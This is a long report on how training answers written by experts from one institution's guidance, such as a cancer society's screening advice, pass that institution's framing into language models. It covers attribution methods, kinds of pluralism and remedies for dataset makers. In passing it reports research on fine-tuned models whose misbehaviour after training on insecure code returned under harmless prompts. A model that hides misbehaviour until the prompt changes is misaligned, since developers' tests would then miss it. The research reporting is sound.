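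Qwen's preference for China doesn't fit this pattern very well. It survived three alternative wordings, appeared across most kinds of dispute, and only weakened when the researchers told Qwen to be as neutral as possible, yet the base model didn't show it. Vo and colleagues' results allow for such cases, because even among the deepest biases, the SFT model's favourite answer matched the base model's only 62% of the time.

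Post-training can also strengthen a weak leaning by making a model more consistent. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared matched base and instruction-trained models and found that the instruction-trained ones gave much less variable answers but had a larger average bias. Its researchers call this soft evidence. Suppose a base model uses the Society's age groups in 60% of its answers, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If later training multiplies the log-odds by four, the odds become 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the share rises to 84%. The leaning came from pretraining, but a comparison of checkpoints would show most of the bias appearing during later training.

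This can't be the whole explanation for Qwen. Multiplying −0.15 by any positive number gives a negative result, so if the test measured the base model correctly, Alibaba's post-training must have added something that favoured China.

Experiments by Graham and colleagues and in *Value Drifts* showed that fine-tuning data can set a direction when its answers consistently take one. The Cancer Society's advice is so widely published that doctors' answers may mainly strengthen a frame the base model already has. A software vendor's private categories may hardly appear outside its own manuals, so if a model uses them, the expert answers are a more likely source. These are rough expectations, and the developer still has to test the particular model.

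### Retraining without the source

The most direct test is to remove the suspected source's examples, repeat the training and see whether the frame disappears. Developers keep the rest of the real training data and repeat every later stage, including preference optimisation, which they don't do in a matched-source experiment. The result therefore applies to the model they built.

Removing 500 answers based on the Society's guidance also removes 500 examples of how to answer a medical question. Developers should therefore train a second version without 500 similar answers from other sources, and compare the two over several seeds.

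In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used this kind of removal on small language models. In one test, they removed sentences containing words like "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). Their largest model then chose the correct sentence in 54% of pairs, down from 86%; guessing would give 50%. Removing facts had much less effect. They deleted sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one. The share of facts the Wikipedia-trained model got right fell from 20.5% to 17.3%.

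A model could also keep a frame after the developer removes its source from the fine-tuning data, especially if several sources share that frame. Suppose some of the doctors worked from hospital leaflets that repeat the Society's age groups, and the developer trains four versions of the model. The figures in this example are invented.

| Training data | Answers using the Society's age groups |
|---|---|
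| All the answers | 70% |
| Without the Society-based answers | 68% |
| Without the leaflet-based answers | 67% |
| Without either | 40% |

Removing both the Society-based and the leaflet-based answers lowers the share by 30 points, but removing only the Society-based answers lowers it by 2 and removing only the leaflet-based answers lowers it by 3, so removing one source at a time makes each seem unimportant. One way to divide the 30 points is to average what each source adds with and without the other. The Society-based answers add 27 points on their own and 2 when the leaflet-based answers are already there, an average of 14.5. The leaflet-based answers add 28 and 3, an average of 15.5. Economists call these averages Shapley values. Calculating them for many sources takes a lot of compute, because each extra source doubles the number of model versions to train.

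Testing individual examples this way is even less practical. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 examples one at a time from a set of 1,024. With 50 seeds, this took 50 × (1 + 50), or 2,550, training runs of a small GPT-2 model. Removing one whole source with five seeds takes 10 runs, plus five for the comparison with similar answers. Even 15 runs may be too many for a large model, so developers may want to look first for clues that take less compute to find.

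### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Developers can feed the same text to the model before and after fine-tuning and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is

δ = average of (activations after − activations before)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, calculated δ from the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They converted δ into words, and also added an enlarged version of it to the model's activations as it wrote. One model had learned false facts about baking from its training data. When the researchers added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about a cake-baking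 method.

The researchers tested 33 models with narrow training of this kind. An AI agent that could see these results and send five prompts identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. In a smaller test, the method worked about as well when the researchers compared the original base model with the final version, so an outsider might not need the checkpoint from just before the expert training.

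Expert-written answers could be much harder to detect, because developers often mix them with other data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training for a particular field left a partial one.

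The traces also mostly revealed the subject of the training. The Society and the Task Force write about the same subject, so a developer who found "mammogram" in δ would learn almost nothing about whose framing the model had picked up. Subtracting the activations of a Task Force copy from those of a Society copy might cancel the shared subject and leave more of the framing, but the researchers didn't test rival sources this way.

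A related method may detect something closer to a viewpoint in a model's activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internals of models with different architectures and found one feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and another for American exceptionalism. When the researchers strengthened the first feature, a model discussed the party even in answers about other countries. However, comparing two finished models doesn't show which stage of training produced a difference between them.

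### Estimating the influence of each example

Influence functions estimate what would happen if developers removed one training example, without the cost of retraining. For a training example z and a test answer q, a common version of the score is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error in predicting a text, and the gradient, ∇L, describes how that error changes with each parameter. The score is high if adjusting the model to predict z better would also make it predict q better. H corrects for the curvature of the error, since an adjustment of the same size can change the error more in some directions than in others. Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

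To look for framing, a developer could compare two test answers that differ in little else. Answer q₁ might present screening every two years as settled, while q₂ says that medical bodies disagree. The examples with the largest values of

I(z, q₁) − I(z, q₂)

should be the ones that most favour the settled version. Sindlinger and colleagues used the same subtraction in their grammar and fact tests, where they already knew which training sentences contained the pattern or fact.

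The scores were right on average but unreliable for individual questions. Up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the easiest grammatical pattern. The best result was 30% for sentences with words like "himself" and 26% for facts from Wikipedia. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". BM25, a standard word-matching method, found the "himself" sentences perfectly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

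Inherited framing is especially hard to trace. If 500 answers share a frame, removing one changes almost nothing, even if the whole set has a large influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also found that redundancy lowered the performance of attribution methods. Two answers that differ in a single feature of style, such as hedging, have nearly identical gradients. The difference between their scores can easily be smaller than the random variation from training order, so a second run might reverse their ranking.

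Vo and colleagues searched the training data for examples that could explain 1,590 of OLMo's biased answers. They found a few clear matches. In one, the prompt asked for a random number and the training answer was 42, which is also the number the fine-tuned model picks most often. But they couldn't trace most of the biases to any one example, and they think the causes are probably spread across many.

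Influence scores based on a single test answer can favour training examples with similar sentence structure instead of similar meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) partly addresses this by scoring examples by their effect on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. The method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions, and simpler versions were more than ten times as fast. A developer could try a direction that separates Society-style answers from Task Force-style ones, although it might pick up house style as well as framing.

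Influence scores also poorly predict what happens when developers remove the highest-scoring examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by measuring how often four open models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence scores to select 2.5% of the SFT examples, then retrained the models with those examples deleted or given double weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of those predicted.

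Rewriting the answers in the selected examples, while keeping the questions, worked much better. The models declined more often when the new answers declined and less often when the new answers didn't, and both changes were larger than when the researchers rewrote randomly chosen examples. The scores were useful for finding examples where a different answer would change the model, even though they hadn't predicted the effect of removing the original one.

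Suppose a developer rewrites the highest-scoring screening answers using the Task Force's statement, and the model stops using the Society's age groups. This wouldn't prove that the old answers taught the model those age groups, because the new answers may have overridden something it learned in pretraining. To find out, the developer would still have to train the model with the old answers removed rather than rewritten.

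## When does a single source reduce value pluralism, and when is it justified?

Whether a frame inherited from the experts' source does harm, and whether a developer should remove it, depend on what the model is for and which kind of pluralism its users need. A university's chatbot should describe degree courses the way the university does, but a general assistant that describes breast screening only as one medical society does may serve many of its users badly.

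### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims, which they call Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

A model is Overton pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

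For a 42-year-old woman at average risk, the reasonable answers about screening include a mammogram every year, one every two years, and waiting until 50. Training on answers written only from the Task Force's statement directly reduces Overton pluralism if every example gives just one of these. The model may still be able to describe the others from pretraining, but the woman would have to think to ask who disagrees. The effect also depends on the source. The American College of Physicians advises doctors to discuss values with women in their forties, so answers written from its guidance alone would leave at least two options open.

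A model is steerably pluralistic if it can answer faithfully from a viewpoint that someone requests. A woman might write, "I'd put up with a lot of false alarms to avoid missing a cancer. What screening schedule suits me?" Single-source training may leave the model's ability to adopt her viewpoint largely intact, because her request supplies a priority that the training answers lacked. But the model might recommend screening every two years whatever she says, or it might exaggerate her preference.

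A change in the model's answers is therefore not enough, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out. They suggest measuring how much closer the answers move to those of real people with the requested viewpoint:

improvement = D(usual answers, people's answers) − D(steered answers, people's answers)

D is a measure of distance. One common choice is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The shares in this example are invented.

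| Schedule | Chosen by women with this priority | Model's usual advice | Model's advice when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Every year | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Every two years | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The request changed the model's advice enormously, but the distance from the women's own choices fell only from 0.8 to 0.7.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Single-source training probably harms this kind of pluralism most. Suppose half of women would choose screening every two years from 40, 30% would choose it yearly, and 20% would wait until 50. A model that always gives the Task Force's answer, every two years from 40, misrepresents the other half. It would closely match the population only on questions where nearly everyone agrees with the source.

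However, matching a population is a poor aim when advising one patient, because her mammogram schedule would in effect be chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for uses such as trying out a survey on a simulated population, but even then a good overall match can hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

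Ordinary alignment training may replace one kind of pluralism, variety between answers, with another, variety within each answer. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, aligned models give less varied answers largely because each answer combines information that the base model would have spread over several. Answers written from one guideline contain little variety to combine, so a model trained on them could lose variety between its answers without gaining any within them.

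### How much of the range do models cover?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured Overton pluralism by asking people whether a model's answer represented their own view. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions about politics and personal values. Each participant answered three questions, voted on other participants' answers, and rated answers from eight models on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike. They counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the model's answer an average rating of at least 4, and calculated

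coverage = number of views covered / number of views people held

On gun control, the participants held six distinct views. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33, and the other seven models covered none. Across all 60 questions, the models averaged 0.35 to 0.41. A model that covered exactly one view per question would have averaged 0.17, so the models beat that but still missed most views.

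These scores may be a little low. About 60 people answered each question, and the researchers divided them into an average of seven groups for the questions about everyday values and nearly ten for the political ones. Some views were therefore held by only one person. When the researchers weighted each view by the number of people who held it, the models' average score rose from 0.39 to 0.48.

A model can also seem neutral and still leave out some people's views. Among seven of the models, those that people considered more politically neutral tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because a bland centrist answer may avoid offending people while representing hardly anyone's views.

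The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate three models released in the second half of 2025. On the 15 political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores don't describe today's assistants, but nothing in them suggests that coverage improves automatically.

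Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided questions that need specialist knowledge, which are the ones developers hire experts to answer. *VITAL* (2025) does cover health, and counts how many values from a prepared list an answer reflects. Prompting a model to be pluralistic worked better than a more complex method that combines several models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that training directly for coverage worked better than either. These results suggest models often leave out views they could have presented.

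A test of coverage can also miss changes in emphasis, since an answer may mention every view but devote most of its space to one. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) tries to detect such changes by measuring how much attention models give to each topic.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePrism, the test that comes closest to expert advice. It contains 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that serve different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient leave. The researchers gave every dilemma to 12 models ten times and to 25 American physicians once. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

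The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, with an average coverage of 0.86. This figure isn't comparable to the scores of about 0.4 above, because an answer only had to mention the relevant principles of medical ethics. In 82% of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. A model can therefore discuss both sides of a decision and still give nearly every patient facing it the same recommendation. This consistency isn't a fault in itself, since a physician who answered the same question ten times would probably be consistent too.

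Users can also narrow the range of views a model presents by accident. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the opinions in about 1,200 Reddit threads and found that the answers covered fewer of those opinions once the user revealed a belief. Reddit's users are not a cross-section of the public, but the effect could matter for screening. A woman who mentions that she likes the idea of yearly mammograms may hear less about their drawbacks.

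### When one source is the right choice

A single source is most clearly justified when an assistant speaks for its institution. *TAMUSA-Chat* (Alsmadi and Alsobeh, 2026) describes a chatbot for Texas A&M University–San Antonio, trained on questions and answers drawn from the university's own web pages and documents. An early prototype had described nonexistent majors as if they were real. A student who asks about the prerequisites for a degree needs this university's rules, and another university's would only confuse them.

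The student also knows whose chatbot it is. If it gives wrong information about financial aid, she knows where to complain, and staff can check its answer against the official page. Alsmadi and Alsobeh worry about the university's liability if a chatbot sounds authoritative and contradicts the official position. A mixture of sources would make such errors harder to trace and correct.

This argument applies to the university's own rules, but not to every question a student might ask. The university has its own interest in whether she borrows money for another year or transfers to a cheaper college.

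Sometimes the law gives one institution a special role. US insurers must fully cover preventive services that the Task Force recommends, as *Socioeconomic and Geographic Differences in Mammography Trends* explains. NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2026) reports that the Task Force's 2024 recommendation led to wider coverage. An insurer's assistant therefore has good reason to rely on the Task Force when a 42-year-old asks whether her plan will pay for a mammogram, but the coverage law doesn't determine whether she should have one.

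Organisations also need consistent decisions. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested whether models weigh the facts of a case as an organisation does. They scored the match from −1 (opposite weights) to 1 (identical relative weights). On fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, ten models scored from −0.21 to 0.84. The lowest-scoring model, GPT-5.4-nano, improved by 0.91 when told which facts the court had treated as important. An organisation therefore can't assume that a general model will follow its policy, and may have to teach it the policy.

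But consistency with one institution is a good reason to use a single source only if the institution's policy is defensible. Weller and Barkett also used a set of old German credit decisions, in which the lender had given an applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight as housing. A model that matched those decisions perfectly would reproduce any discrimination in them.

### What users of a general assistant can't see

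People who use a general assistant didn't choose its source institution. A woman on the NHS website can see whose advice she is reading and compare it with someone else's. If a chatbot learned the same advice from examples written by doctors, its answer may not mention the NHS, and she has no particular reason to look for another view.

Doctors have leanings too, but different patients see different doctors and can ask for a second opinion. Chandak and colleagues use the term "deployment monoculture" for the risk that one model becomes the default adviser and everyone gets advice shaped by the same priorities. They found no significant difference between the variation in priorities among the 12 models and that among the physicians, but a patient who uses only one model doesn't benefit from this variation.

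A hidden source can also hinder institutions that have good reason to use their own sources. Suppose an English hospital builds its patient service on a general assistant whose training answers came from the American College of Radiology. The hospital can instruct the assistant to follow NHS policy, but instructions don't always work. In the credit test, all five models had a match of 0.21 or less after being told about the lender's weights. The models did not fully adopt weights on traits such as sex, which may be good in that case, but a hospital with a reasonable policy could have a similar problem.

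Relying on a single source does less harm when a question involves little disagreement about values. A software vendor's manual is an obvious source for what an error code means, and most users lose nothing if the model learns the vendor's explanation. The harm could be considerable, though, if the model also learns to treat that vendor's product as the natural choice.

### Where experts' authority ends

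The dispute over screening women in their forties for breast cancer is partly about facts and partly about values. According to NEJM Clinician, the American College of Physicians kept its recommended starting age at 50, drawing on the systematic reviews used by the Task Force and by Canadian and European bodies. *Screening for Breast Cancer*, a comparison of guidelines, reports that European and Australian bodies advised against screening all women in their forties on the basis of the same studies that led several American bodies to recommend starting at 40.

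The bodies can use the same studies and still disagree on the facts. The American College of Physicians (2026), in *New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo biennial mammography*, calls the benefits for women in their forties "uncertain". The Task Force put more trust in new modelling.

A rough calculation shows how far the facts can take us. By the Task Force's estimates, starting at 40 instead of 50 averts 1.3 deaths per 1,000 women, and adds 2 overdiagnoses and about 520 false alarms. Suppose a woman thinks one overdiagnosis is as bad as 50 false alarms. The added harm per death averted is then

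(520 + 2 × 50) / 1.3 ≈ 480 false alarms

If she thinks preventing a death is worth more than 480 false alarms, starting at 40 suits her; otherwise, waiting does. That threshold would fall to about 440 if there were half as many added overdiagnoses, and rise to about 710 if she considered an overdiagnosis as bad as 200 false alarms. Better evidence could settle the number of overdiagnoses, but a trial can't determine how bad one would be for her.

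Experts therefore have authority over the estimates, their uncertainty, and which claims the evidence rules out. They have no special authority over how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death. Medical ethics doesn't settle that either. Chandak and colleagues note that its most widely used framework lists respect for the patient's wishes, benefit, avoidance of harm, and justice, and deliberately leaves them unranked. Many patients still want a doctor's recommendation, and a doctor who knows what a patient cares about can give a good one, but an expert writing an example answer for thousands of strangers doesn't have that knowledge.

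Public bodies have a different kind of authority. The NHS has to decide whom to invite for screening, and it answers to an elected government for that decision. This entitles it to set policy for England, but not to decide the default advice a chatbot gives a woman in Texas.

### Does adding rivals create false balance?

Experts often agree because the evidence is strong. In those cases, adding a rival source would make a weak position look respectable. For example, the warning that *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator doesn't need an opposing view from a wellness magazine. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that models struggled to do so.

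This definition of a reasonable answer allows false balance, because a common medical misconception could qualify just by being popular. The definition does permit further restrictions, for example for safety. Under a stricter rule, factual claims would count as reasonable based on evidence, and popularity would matter only when people disagree about how to weigh outcomes.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity alongside coverage. Validity is the share of the model's answers that belong in the reasonable set. For the age to start screening, that set might be 40, 45 and 50.

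| What the model presents | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 40, 45 and 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 40, 45 and 50, plus a claim that mammograms cause most breast cancers | 1 | 3/4 |

A test that measured only coverage would give the last two answers the same score.

The objection is weaker when the apparent agreement comes from a single-source dataset. Doctors who all write from the Task Force's statement will agree with each other even if the evidence is weak. Agreement between bodies that reviewed the evidence separately is much more informative. The bodies discussed here all recommend or offer mammograms for women in their late fifties, so an assistant can fairly tell a 57-year-old that this is mainstream advice. They disagree about screening at 42, and an assistant that tells a 42-year-old so is describing expert opinion accurately.

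### Who chooses the institutions?

Even with more sources, someone still has to choose them. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises this difficulty by asking what counts as reasonable, "and for whom?" Chandak and colleagues raise the same problem about letting several models vote on a medical decision, since choosing which models vote is itself a value judgment.

Weighting every institution equally doesn't make the choice of sources neutral. Wu and Bodhwani observe that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even when nobody has changed their mind. The ASCO Post's *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines* reports that the College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging issued a joint statement against the College of Physicians' guidance. If, for example, a developer gives equal weight to the Task Force, the College of Physicians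 and the College of Radiology, a third of the examples will recommend yearly screening from age 40. Adding the Society of Breast Imaging raises that share to half.

Institutions may also share a culture, a funder or a professional training. If the judgments of n institutions have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Four institutions with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.4, even if each supplies a quarter of the examples. Four American specialist societies could easily be this similar, and no weighting of their answers would produce a view that all of them leave out.

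Adding rival experts may not be enough either, if developers pool their ratings without recording who gave them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard preference training then ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters put yearly screening first, an explanation of both schedules second and two-yearly screening last, while the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Yearly screening wins 60% of its comparisons, the explanation 50% and two-yearly screening 40%. Although no rater put the explanation last, a chatbot trained to give the highest-ranked answer would recommend yearly screening to everyone.

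The people who lose out can be those who most need the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot with mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often, even to students who can't afford college without it.

Developers also have little research to guide their choice. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found none that met their criteria for measuring Overton pluralism separately by country or social group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' scores are based on what Americans consider reasonable. Women in England, whose health service first invites them for screening at 50 or later, could consider a quite different range of views on screening reasonable.

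These objections show that no selection of institutions is neutral, but they don't show that one institution is as good as several. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score rose from about 0.39 to 0.69, a large improvement, although nearly a third of the views were still missing and no single answer contained all the rest. A developer who chooses several institutions and names them also gives users a decision they can challenge. If the doctors all used one guideline because it was convenient, users may never learn there was anything to challenge.

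## What can the makers of a dataset do about it?

A team building a training set can work against inherited framing at every stage, from choosing sources to publishing the data. Researchers have tested some of the possible remedies, but none of the tests used experts working from a real institution's materials.

### Using more than one institution

The most direct remedy is to have experts answer the same questions using materials from two or more institutions. The main drawback is that a team with a fixed budget can then ask fewer questions.

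Suppose a team can pay for 1,000 answers about breast screening. Doctors could answer 1,000 questions from the American Cancer Society's guidance. Or they could answer 500 questions twice, once from that guidance and once from the Task Force's statement. With 1,000 questions, the model sees more unusual cases, such as women with breast implants. But suppose 20% of the Society-based answers mention overdiagnosis (the figures in this example are invented). The margin of error is

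1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025

so the team knows the share to within 2.5 percentage points, but nothing in the data shows whether 20% is low.

With 500 pairs, the team can find out. Suppose that in 35% of the pairs only the Task Force answer mentions overdiagnosis, and in 5% only the Society answer does. The gap is 30 points, with a margin of

1.96 × √[(0.35 + 0.05 − 0.30²) / 500] ≈ 0.05

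A compromise keeps most of the coverage. Doctors answer 100 questions from both sources, and the team divides another 800 between the two at random.

| Plan for 1,000 answers | Questions covered | Answers from each institution | Questions answered from both | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 1,000 | 1,000 and 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| Two sources for every question | 500 | 500 and 500 | 500 | 30 points, ± 5 |
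| Two sources, partly overlapping | 900 | 500 and 500 | 100 | 30 points, ± 11 |

The overlapping plan is probably best for most teams, since it gives up only a tenth of the questions and can still detect a large gap. A team that wants to run a matched-source experiment should pair every question, so both copies of the model train on the same ones.

When a dataset draws on two institutions that disagree, some examples have to give both recommendations and explain what the choice depends on. If every example gives only one institution's advice, the model may alternate between the two without describing the disagreement. Examples that cover both take longer to write.

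The list of questions needs care too. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) shows how researchers can match two sources on a large scale. The study took 52,304 political articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an AI-written rival from Elon Musk's company xAI, and trained the same base models separately on each encyclopedia's versions. The training settings were identical, so the source text was the main difference. But keeping only the shared articles removes any difference in framing that comes from which subjects each encyclopedia covers. A team that takes all its questions from the Society's web page would similarly miss the framing in the page's choice of topics, even if doctors answered every question from two sources. Questions that patients have asked are a better starting point.

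### The pull towards one licensed supplier

The ROSS ruling may lead teams to use a single source. This is an inference from the ruling and from how licences usually work, and no one has measured the effect.

The court decided that ROSS's use of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair use, so a cautious company will now want permission before its experts write training examples from a publisher's material. Each publisher requires a separate negotiation, fee and legal review. If a licence costs $50,000 and each answer costs $40, the price ROSS paid for a memo, 1,000 answers cost $90,000 with one licensed source and $140,000 with two. Some publishers may also refuse, as Thomson Reuters did when ROSS asked for a subscription.

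The pull toward a single publisher's sources could be weak. ROSS was building a competitor to Westlaw, and a company with a different kind of product might have a better defence against a copyright claim. Copyright also doesn't cover the law or medical facts. Lawyers can work from court opinions and doctors from trial results, although this takes longer than using a publisher's summary. A team that can afford only one full licence could ask a second publisher for permission to use its material for just the 100 overlapping questions.

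### Outlining the answer first

The team can ask experts to outline each answer before they open the sources. For a question about when to start screening, a doctor might list the woman's family history, the possible harms, the points on which doctors disagree and her right to decline. That way, the doctor has decided what the answer should cover before she opens the Task Force's statement to check her facts and add figures.

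If an outline takes ten minutes, 1,000 of them take about 167 hours. That would cost $15,000 at $90 an hour, the highest rate Zhang and colleagues paid raters for Community Alignment, though many physicians would charge more.

No one seems to have tested this method with experts. The closest evidence comes from Parmar and colleagues' work on crowdworkers, who repeated a common word pattern much less often when they wrote without seeing sample questions. Specialists may benefit less, because a doctor who has followed one guideline for ten years can reproduce its categories from memory. She may also remember an old version, so she still has to check the facts afterwards.

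A team could test the method on its own project by asking for outlines on a random half of the questions. Reviewers would then check the answers in both halves against a list of points drawn from several institutions and count how many each half covers. The team could also keep the outlines and compare them with the answers. If doctors often list overdiagnosis in the outline and then leave it out of the answer, they are probably following the source instead of their own judgment.

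### Naming the source in the answer

"The Task Force recommends screening every two years" is only slightly longer than "You should be screened every two years", and it shows the user whose advice she is getting. Developers might also hope that the model will learn the advice as a fact about the Task Force rather than as the only correct view. Tests of labels in training data give some support to this hope, but also show several ways it could fail.

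The most relevant test is by Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They had a language model answer political prompts from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then trained copies of a small Llama model on these answers with no label, with a correct viewpoint label in the prompt, or with the labels shuffled. Afterwards they gave the model a label it had never seen in training, "UNBIASED", and tested whether it treated opposing requests on the same topic equally well.

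| Model | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| Original, before this training | 82.0% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |

The results are averages over five training runs. Slanted training without labels lowered scores by 32.2 points, and correct labels reduced that loss by 15 points. Shuffled labels made no difference, so the benefit came from what the labels meant, not from extra text in the prompt. The judge and the model that wrote the training answers were both versions of Claude, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as evidence of the direction of the effects, not their exact size.

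These labels described a viewpoint in a full sentence, while "the Task Force" is only a name. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a name can have the same effect. They first taught a small Qwen model that "Alice" answers in capital letters and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Then they trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with one of the names in the prompt. Training with "You are Bob" made the model less inclined to use Spanish when that prompt was absent, about as much as training with a prompt that described the habit directly. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. A name may therefore work only if the model has already learned what it stands for, and even then not reliably. Most models' training data contains a lot about the Task Force, but it may contain very little about a small software vendor.

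Labelling only some of the answers can also change which ones the model imitates. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers that was half Spanish and half French. When they trained it without labels, it later replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they labelled the Spanish half by adding "You always speak in Spanish" to its training prompts, the model reliably replied in French to prompts without the label. If a team labelled the Society's answers and left the Task Force's unlabelled, the model could adopt the Task Force's framing by default.

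A label may even increase a source's influence. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers tagged statements as coming from a reliable or unreliable source. In later training, the models learned slightly more from new statements that carried the reliable source's tag. An institution whose facts are always correct could gain the same advantage for its framing. Warnings don't provide much protection either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models trained on false documents came to treat them as true even when the documents opened with a disclaimer saying they were false, although the disclaimers weakened the effect.

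Labels can also hide a problem from the developer. Tan and colleagues had found that calling a model a "malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompt greatly reduced bad behaviour elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code with this label, and found that substantial misbehaviour returned under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". Similarly, a model might seem free of the Society's framing in the developer's tests but show it under a hospital's instructions, so developers should test with several different prompts.

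Almost all these experiments put the label before the text, whereas a doctor would put it inside the answer. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a pretraining method that adds each document's web address for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without addresses. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the addresses served mainly to group documents by source. A fine-tuning team could try something similar, but a few hundred answers may be too few for a model to learn such groups.

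Naming the source in every answer is still worthwhile, because it helps the user even if the model adopts the source's whole framing. But a phrase like "The Task Force recommends" only identifies who made the recommendation, so she still can't tell what the doctor left out.

### Asking a reviewer from elsewhere

A reviewer who trained under a different institution is more likely to notice omissions. For answers written from the College of Radiology's statement, the reviewer could be a family doctor from England. The team should ask her to mark any errors and anything she would have told the patient differently.

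She doesn't need to read the whole set, because a consistent frame shows up quickly. If doctors elsewhere would mention overdiagnosis in 45% of their answers, the probability that ten of those answers would all omit it is 0.55¹⁰, or about 1 in 400. Reading thirty answers should therefore reveal the most obvious omissions and take a day or less. Correcting the omissions in 1,000 answers takes much longer.

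This remedy also seems to be untested. It can work only if the reviewer can change the answers, not just choose between drafts that share the frame. She also brings a frame of her own, and an English doctor might "correct" a reasonable answer about yearly screening only because the NHS doesn't offer it. The team should treat her comments as evidence of a difference between institutions and decide whether the answer needs to mention it.

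### Giving raters a real choice of values

For preference data, the team can ask a model for candidate answers with diverse values, as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment. The instruction takes little effort to add, and models learned a chosen value far better from the resulting pairs than from pairs made without it, even those drawn from 21 different models. With the instruction, 53% of four-answer sets had at least one answer that stressed economic and physical security, up from 30%.

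The researchers then collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. In the first round of each conversation, people chose among three of the deliberately varied answers and one ordinary answer. They also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons, which helps show whether they were responding to values or style.

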